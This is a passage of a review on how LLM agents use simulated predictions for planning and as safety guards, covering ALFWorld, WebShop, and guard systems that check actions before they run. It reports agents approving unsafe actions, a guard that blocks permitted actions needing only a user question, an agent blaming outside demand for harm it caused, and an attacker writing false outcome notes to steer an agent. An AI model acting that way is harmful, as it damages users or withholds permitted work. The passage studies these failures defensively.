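Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 full games of up to 40 steps each. Llama-8B was too weak to include. At every step, the agent proposed its own candidate actions, wrote a note for each and took the action with the highest score. For an action such as going to a shelf or opening a drawer, one new kind of note repeated what the agent had last seen there, or stated that the agent hadn't been there, without making a prediction.

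| Agent | Qwen-27B, success | Qwen-27B, average steps | Gemma-31B, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, no scoring | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Scores candidates without notes | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
| Notes on what each action is for | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
| Notes that recall past observations | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| Own predictions, shuffled among candidates | 76.1% | 20.8 | not tested |
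| Own predictions | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
| True outcomes | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Over whole games, agents did about as well with their own predictions as with true outcomes, with a difference of two games for Qwen-27B and one for Gemma-31B. Yet when Qwen-27B followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was not there about two thirds of the time.

Chen and Chen argue that the predictions work as reminders. Without a prediction, the scorer gets only a command such as "go to shelf 3" and has to search the history to work out what it would achieve. A prediction for a place the agent has already searched tends to repeat what the agent saw there, which indicates to the scorer that going back is pointless. The share of Qwen-27B's moves that returned to a searched place fell from 39% to 32%.

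In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched the shelves again and ran out of time. When it used its own predictions, it imagined one watch on an armchair and another on a dresser. It went to the armchair, found nothing, and searched other likely places until it found a watch in a drawer. It finished in 16 steps. The dresser did have a watch on it, but the agent never went there.

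The notes that only recalled past observations support this reading for Qwen-27B, since they raised its score by 6.0 points, compared with 9.0 for its own predictions. But they raised Gemma-31B's score by only 1.5 points (two games), compared with 6.0 for its own predictions, so the evidence that memory explains most of the gain comes from one model. The scorer's prompt also contained only the last ten steps. If the recall notes drew on the whole game, they could have added facts that were no longer in the prompt, as well as repeating ones that were.

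The predictions also contained some information about the future. When Qwen-27B followed a prediction that placed its target somewhere new, it found the target 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without notes. Chen and Chen attribute this to general beliefs about where household objects tend to be. Guesses this much better than the base rate are still useful, so part of the gain could count as weak foresight.

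Gemma-31B's results are less encouraging for lookahead. Scoring candidates without notes lowered its success rate below that of acting directly, and adding its own predictions only raised the rate back to about the same level. Even with true outcomes, it did no better than acting directly. A study that compared only scoring with and without its own predictions would report a six-point gain from simulation.

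The experiments cover one step of lookahead in one text game with predictable rules, using open models of up to 31 billion parameters. The full games used a single sampling seed. Qwen-27B also ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A stronger model that reasons before scoring might recall the relevant facts without writing a prediction first, in which case the notes would add less.

### True outcomes in other environments

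An earlier experiment on websites also found a large benefit from true outcomes. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 tasks from WebArena and asked them to pick from ten candidates the action a person had chosen. The models were right 49% of the time on average. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it could see the page that each action really led to. Even with this perfect one-step foresight, it chose wrongly in 27% of cases.

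The same models were poor at predicting those pages. Given the true next page and a similar one from the same episode, they picked the true one 54.75% of the time, barely better than chance. As expected from this, their predictions did little for an agent. Chae and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini on 200 tasks:

| What the scorer sees for each candidate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
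| The action only | 36 (18.0%) |
| A prediction from a prompted model | 35 (17.5%) |
| A description of the changes from a trained model | 44 (22.0%) |
| A full next page from a trained model | 29 (14.5%) |

The trained model was trained on about 14,000 recorded web steps, so its predictions could give the agent information it lacked, as Qwen-27B's notes did for Llama-8B. But the lead of eight tasks could be partly luck. Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 of the trained model's wrong predictions by type. Of these, 42% included something made up, such as a product the store doesn't sell, and another 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

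False predictions can also do harm. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent chose the same action as a stronger teacher when given no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect predictions. Compared with having no predictions, the agent matched the teacher more often with perfect predictions and less often with noisy ones.

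They therefore hide any prediction with a low confidence score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This should catch predictions where the model was uncertain what to write. It may miss fluent mistakes, such as the prompted ALFWorld simulator's statement that a tissue box was on the table, because stock phrases tend to get high probabilities.

In some environments, the missing information is what other people will do. Diplomacy is a board game in which all players reveal their moves at once. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent proposed several moves and chose among them using a language model's prediction of the next board. When the prediction could use the other players' actual moves, considering more candidates won the agent more territory. Without those moves, the same language model gave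 the agent almost no benefit, and better knowledge of the rules wouldn't have closed that gap.

### A perfect simulator that agents had to choose to use

Chen and Chen's planner compared the notes automatically. An agent that decides when to simulate can go wrong in more ways. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models that work with both images and text. The models could safely try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions they received were always right. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding the way through a home, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing the box-pushing game Sokoban.

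| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
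| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 30% of tasks. Six of the nine did worse when it was available, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved. The usage rates imply that each model attempted 684 tasks, so the GPT-5 models' gains of one or two points could easily be noise. The drops are more convincing because they occurred in six models from three families.

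GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, or about eight more wins in 64 games. But it used the simulator in only 13 of those games, so the simulator could explain the whole gain only if it turned a loss into a win in most of those 13.

To find out why accurate predictions didn't help, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the cases in which the simulator changed the result. Agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. Some misread the simulated result or lost track of the task. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and knowing when to act on it. They recommend that agents simulate several alternatives and compare them, instead of using the simulator to confirm a single guess.

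That recommendation is consistent with Chen and Chen's results. Their planner gave the scorer the true outcome of every candidate, and all three models made better choices at single decisions. The difference suggests that accurate predictions are easier to use when a fixed procedure compares them. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

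### The errors that change a decision

Researchers can also keep the agent the same and change which facts the simulator gets wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) does this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six of them matter for the task, including the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The other six, such as the colour of a light or the position of a wandering object, are irrelevant to the task.

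One study built simulators by adding random noise to the true rules, and chose which numbers received it. Two of these simulators had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the simulator that had all its noise on irrelevant numbers, the same as with a perfect simulator, but 37% of the time with the one that had most of its noise on relevant numbers.

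They also propose a measure called decision-relevant prediction error. For a rollout of H steps, it is

(1/H) · Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ · (ŝₜ,ⱼ − sₜ,ⱼ)²

averaged over many rollouts. Here ŝₜ,ⱼ is the predicted value of number j at step t, sₜ,ⱼ is its true value, and wⱼ is its weight. Irrelevant numbers get a weight of zero. Across 55 simulators, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the agent's success, compared with −0.25 for total error. A value of −1 would mean that a larger error always went with lower success.

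Part of this result follows from the design, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. The measure also worked poorly for simulators trained on data rather than corrupted with deliberate noise. Among seven trained networks, the one with the lowest error on the relevant numbers succeeded only 4% of the time. That network had never been trained to predict the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

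Another network had learned from random play, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that picking up the key means the agent is carrying it. It therefore predicted that every plan to go through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. This is the same kind of failure as the missing tiebreak rule in Aguilar Martín's chess-like game.

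Whether an error matters also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, the light's colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. A simulator that got the colour wrong was harmless in the first version, where success was 97%, but it reduced success to 82% in the second.

Wang and colleagues knew which six numbers mattered because they had designed the world. When they tried to learn the weights from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers. This is a serious problem for text, because a web page may contain hundreds of facts and nobody has marked which ones matter.

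*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such a list by checking how a prediction affects another model's behaviour. The method uses a fixed language model to measure how likely the agent's next action in a recorded episode is, first after the real page and then after the predicted page. If the two likelihoods are close, the prediction has kept the information that mattered for that action. If the average probability per token falls from 0.8 to 0.08 because the product to click on is missing from the predicted page, the score is 0.1 out of 1.

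They compared this measure with common alternatives by making two damaged versions of each WebShop page. They removed products the agent didn't need from the first version, and the product it was about to click on from the second. A useful measure should score the first version higher.

| Measure | Irrelevant products removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.803 | 0.961 |
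| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Effect on the next action | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The three similarity measures ranked the pages in the wrong order because removing a single product leaves most of the page intact. The behaviour measure was bound to do well on this test, which defines harm by the next action.

Training a simulator on this measure barely changed its one-step exact match in WebShop, from 79.05% to 79.19%. Huang and colleagues then counted how many of the tasks an agent could solve in the real store were still solved when they replayed its actions from the simulator there. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 10 of 29 to 14 of 29. That gain is small, but the share rose in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent, simulator and environment and never fell. In TextWorld, the new simulator also gave a very weak agent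 19 false successes in 200 games, down from 85.

The better simulator made little difference to lookahead. GPT-4o succeeded on 19.0% of WebShop tasks without lookahead, 26.0% with lookahead using the ordinary simulator, and 26.5% using the better one. The difference between the simulators is one task out of 200. Huang and colleagues didn't include a placebo, so the seven-point gain from lookahead with the ordinary simulator could come from accurate predictions, from reminders like those in ALFWorld, or from comparing several candidates.

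Two other groups also judge predictions by what an agent needs to know. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this only when checking predictions after training, using a separate judge that accepts a mistake only if it is unlikely to affect the agent's next decision. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) rewards a prediction during training if a judge, given only that prediction, can tell the true next page from a page that a different action led to. This should discourage vague descriptions that would fit any action. The method improved both the ranking of actions and the agent's success on WebArena-Lite. But two pages can differ in ways that are irrelevant to the user's goal, so a prediction could pass this test and still leave out the important difference.

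### Longer rollouts and difficult steps

Chen and Chen tested only one-step lookahead, so we can only infer what their results imply for deeper rollouts. If a prediction helps mainly by reminding the agent what it already knows about an action, the first step may provide most of the benefit, while further steps would still add errors. Success would then peak at a short horizon even though the agent gained little foresight. The depth curves from web and household agents can't rule this out.

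A longer rollout might also remind the agent of a fact that a shorter one would not. In the file example, the model doesn't need to consider whether report.txt still exists until the fourth step, and reaching that step could prompt it to recall the deletion. Running the placebo test at each depth, with true, shuffled and recalled notes, would show which of these effects is larger.

Wang and colleagues varied the depth in their grid world, planning one, two and four steps ahead. Noise on irrelevant numbers was harmless at every depth, while noise on relevant numbers did more damage the further ahead the agent planned. However, their planner used the exact value of each position as its terminal value estimate. With exact values, one step of lookahead is enough to find the best action, so extra steps could only do harm. The experiment therefore shows how relevant errors build up, but not when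 a longer horizon is worth the risk.

The difficulty of a rollout may depend less on its length than on a few hard steps. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. They had each model simulate the last quarter, half, three quarters or all of a correct plan, after running any earlier steps in the real game. The model then had to predict the final score and whether the game was over and won.

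Accuracy fell as the models simulated more of the plan. But games with more steps weren't always harder, and some long ones were easy because the models knew the subject well. When Yang and colleagues asked the models to suggest the next action instead, accuracy was extremely low at a few key steps, and those steps mattered more than the total number of steps.

Suppose a model predicts each of nine easy steps correctly 99% of the time and a hard tenth step correctly 50% of the time. The rollout has a 91% chance of still being correct after nine steps and a 46% chance after ten. Stopping at nine would keep the rollout accurate, but if the tenth step decides whether the plan succeeds, the agent wouldn't learn whether the plan is likely to work. So a fixed horizon, or a rule that stops when the model's confidence drops, can end the rollout just before the decisive step. This too is an inference,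 because Yang and colleagues didn't test different stopping points. The agent might do better to get a real observation at that step, if it can do so safely.

The test also included only plans that work, so it penalized a simulator for rejecting a good plan but not for approving every plan. For an agent choosing among plans, approving a bad one can be the more harmful mistake, and longer rollouts give the simulator more chances to make it.

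## Simulating irreversible actions and delayed harm

Replanning can't undo an irreversible action, so a safety check by simulation has to come before the action, when the harm is furthest away. Rollouts run later, as the harm gets closer, will be shorter and more accurate, but the agent will already have acted.

### A check before checkout

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested this kind of check in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Before buying a product, the agent used their fine-tuned simulator to predict the outcome. It bought the product only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows success rates by the maximum number of checks allowed per task.

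| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
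| Average | 30.2% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

Every agent did better with checks than without, but on average the entire gain came from the first two checks. The percentages imply roughly 100 to 200 tasks per agent, so many of the differences between columns amount to only a few tasks. GPT-4o's gain at 50 checks is about eight tasks, and GPT-5's at four checks is about five.

Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks fill the agent's history with simulated attempts, which changes how the agent behaves. The simulator then becomes less reliable, as it did with agents whose behavior differed from that in its training data. They recommend two to ten checks.

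Repeated checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase, which is another case of model exploitation. If the simulator approves 5% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes two bad purchases has about a 10% chance of having at least one approved. With 50 proposals, the chance is about 92%.

Li and colleagues don't report how many bad purchases the check prevented or how many good ones it blocked. They also had no control condition, such as a check that sent the agent back to the shop at random, so some of the gain may come from extra shopping.

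The test provides little evidence about delayed harm, because WebShop scores the purchase immediately. The simulator had to predict only one step, and it started from real pages that the agent had already visited.

### Two ways to miss a delayed harm

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old records, and the harm appears eight steps later, when it needs one of them. The agent would miss the harm if it simulated only one to three steps, the horizon that gave the best task success in the experiments that varied depth. It can also miss the harm in a longer rollout that already contains an error, such as one where the simulated agent opens a record that no longer exists.

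This example uses invented numbers to show how often the second failure would happen. By the geometric rule, a rollout with first-error rate e is still correct when the harm appears, d steps later, with probability c = (1 − e)^d. A correct rollout always shows a real harm and never invents one. A rollout that has gone wrong shows harm with probability q, whatever the truth. Then:

P(alarm if the action is harmful) = c + (1 − c) · q

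P(alarm if the action is harmless) = (1 − c) · q

The table uses a first-error rate of 5% and a q of 5%. It covers 10,000 actions, of which 100 (1%) are harmful.

| Steps until the harm | Rollouts still correct | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 91 | 9 | 48 | 65% |
| 8 | 66% | 68 | 32 | 167 | 29% |
| 20 | 36% | 39 | 61 | 318 | 11% |

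With eight-step rollouts, the simulation catches 68% of the harmful actions, but only 29% of the actions it flags are harmful. With two-step rollouts, it catches 91%, and 65% of the actions it flags are harmful. If the agent stopped the eight-step rollout at step five, it would flag about 1% of harmful and harmless actions alike, so the check would be useless.

Making the simulator more pessimistic doesn't solve the problem. If rollouts that had gone wrong showed harm half the time, the check would catch 83 of the 100 harms at eight steps, but it would also raise about 1,670 false alarms. Reducing the error rate improves both numbers. At a first-error rate of 1%, the check would catch 93 harms with 38 false alarms.

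A simulator may tend to err by predicting success, as Llama-8B did when it predicted that most impossible actions would work. Chen and Chen warn that an agent that trusts optimistic simulations may take actions whose preconditions don't hold. They also point out that an attacker could write false notes about outcomes to steer the agent's choice.

### Guards that predict the consequences

Several research groups have built guards, separate models that examine each proposed action and can stop it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the delayed harm it aims to prevent. An agent setting up a project upgrades the computer's main copy of Python. The project now runs, but other software that relied on the old version breaks.

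The SafePred guard avoids long rollouts, which the paper describes as unreliable on screens that change or contain attacks. In one call, a language model predicts what will change on the screen and, in general terms, how the action will affect the rest of the task. It also lists any safety rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and proposes another action. The prediction works more like a terminal value estimate than a rollout, so the guard can warn about a distant harm without simulating the steps in between.

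The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is thin. On 44 desktop tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text, an agent built on GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 41 tasks without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. The agent also followed the rules in all 44 with a general safety prompt, although the prompt cut its completion rate from 22.7% to 2.3%. SafePred's published completion rate of 35.0% isn't a possible result for 44 tasks and matches its score on the full benchmark, so its effect on completion of these tasks is unclear. The tasks also test only whether the agent breaks a rule, not whether harm follows. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms.

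SafePred labelled 90.6% of actions correctly on recorded steps from a test of attacks on web agents, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. A guard that judged actions against written rules, without a prediction step, labelled 89.4% correctly and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for phone agents that first rejects openly harmful requests. Before each action, a model with 8 billion parameters reads the screen, predicts in words what the next screen will show, and labels the action safe or unsafe. On recordings of 102 unsafe and 102 safe runs, the model missed 21 of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 41 of the safe ones. At those error rates, if only 1% of runs were unsafe, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

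The alarms were also poorly timed. The test gave 1 point for naming the exact step at which a run first became unsafe and 0 for being off by five steps or more. The model averaged 0.36. An alarm two steps late may be good enough for reviewing a recording, but it can't prevent an irreversible action.

Yu and colleagues also tested the full guard on live tasks. Their scores imply that an agent built on GPT-5.1 completed about 37% of high-risk tasks without the guard and 13% with it. The agent also completed fewer low-risk tasks with the guard, about 65% compared with 92%. Most of the protection seems to come from checking actions. A smaller agent completed about 43% of high-risk tasks without the guard, 38% with only the request filter, and 13% with only the action check. The action check both predicts outcomes and judges them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. A model trained without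 safety data to predict phone screens caught 52 of the 102 unsafe runs, fewer than the 65 caught by the general model it was built from.

### How much a forecast adds

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the prediction itself. Its guard reads the run so far, briefly summarizes what is likely to happen, and then decides whether the run is safe. The paper tests the guard without its forecast and with a summary of the true future. The table shows how often an attack or unsafe plan succeeded on three benchmarks.

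| What the guard reads | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run so far | 7.8% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 12.3% |
| The run and its own forecast | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| The run and the true future | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

The guard's own forecast provided about 70% of the improvement that the true future did. It also reduced needless interruptions, since agents completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with the forecast and 55.7% without it. The forecast helped much more here than in ALFWorld, where models' own predictions barely improved single decisions.

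A guard trained without forecasting did even worse, at 14.9%, than the one trained with forecasts and then tested without them. This suggests that the mismatch between training and testing doesn't fully explain the drop when forecasts are removed. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a placebo forecast, so the benefit could come partly from restating the risks already visible in the run.

They also limited how much of each run the guard could read. When the guard could read only the first quarter, 28.0% of attacks and unsafe plans succeeded on average, compared with 7.2% when it could read the whole run. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer, the figures were 49.8% and 7.5%. If the irreversible action comes early, the guard may have to decide before most of the evidence is available.

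*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts harm without writing its predictions as text. It uses a small network that keeps a numerical summary of the run and estimates both the immediate danger and the danger building up over several steps. Danger builds up, for example, when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to that folder. In tests on long unsafe runs, the guard stepped in before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. In live use on a benchmark, its safety rate was lower, at 72.9%, and the agent kept 90.4% of its usefulness.

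None of these studies measures how the share of missed harms changes with the delay between action and harm, and none reports results from agents in everyday use.

### Plausible predictions that omit the danger

A correct prediction can still be useless as a safety check. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. The simulator predicts that the update will install successfully, which may be true, but the prediction leaves out the source.

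Hu and colleagues had people rate 3,000 predictions from ten open models, and the raters judged 86.1% of them plausible. But on the unsafe cases, the models' answers included only 23% to 38% of the details needed to judge whether the action was allowed. Adding the predicted future to the original page didn't reliably improve decisions, and the prediction alone wasn't an adequate substitute for the page.

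Each model also had to decide whether to carry out the action, ask the user or block it. In 240 of the 300 cases, the action either needed further permission to be safe or was unsafe even with permission.

| Model | Unsafe actions approved, out of 240 | Asked the user when it should have, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 36 |
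| WebSynthesis-8B, a web simulator | 0 | 0 |

All five models approved at least 95% of the 60 safe actions. WebSynthesis-8B approved no unsafe actions, but it also blocked every action for which asking the user a question would have been enough. The set-up differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking, but it does show that a guard can miss few harms and still block too much.

### Deciding what to check

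An agent that simulates only the actions it flags as suspicious will miss many harms. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) sorted 1,224 episodes in which agents caused harm in simulated homes. In 48.7% of them, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. In another 26.2%, it mentioned one of them but never addressed what its action would do. If the agents had been given a simulator to call when they chose, they probably would not have used it in most of these cases. Similarly, agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* often did not use a simulator even when it was perfect.

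An agent also has to connect a delayed harm with the action that caused it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had agents run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, customers who received incomplete deliveries gradually ordered less. Across 323 of these runs, agents wrote down the link between the falling orders and their own shortfalls in 21.4%, and also protected all their customers within three days of making the connection in only 3.7%. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for the falling orders, and it didn't turn on the protection until day 71.

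These agents worked from real records, without a simulator, but a scorer reading a long rollout faces the same problem. It may detect a drop in orders in week six without tracing it to a decision in week one. Comparing rollouts with and without that decision would make the connection easier to see, provided both stayed accurate.

Some harmful actions can be caught without simulation. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies fixed rules that check an action before it runs. Some rules are exact, so an action that fails one is definitely wrong. Others compare the action with an incomplete reference, such as a list of known command options, and these cause all the false alarms. To address this, the paper lets the check abstain when the result is uncertain.

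In the file example, an ordinary program could check the four planned commands and detect that the last one needs a file that the first one deletes. The agent could also move report.txt to a temporary folder until it had sent the figures. If the plan then failed, the agent could restore the file when it replanned.
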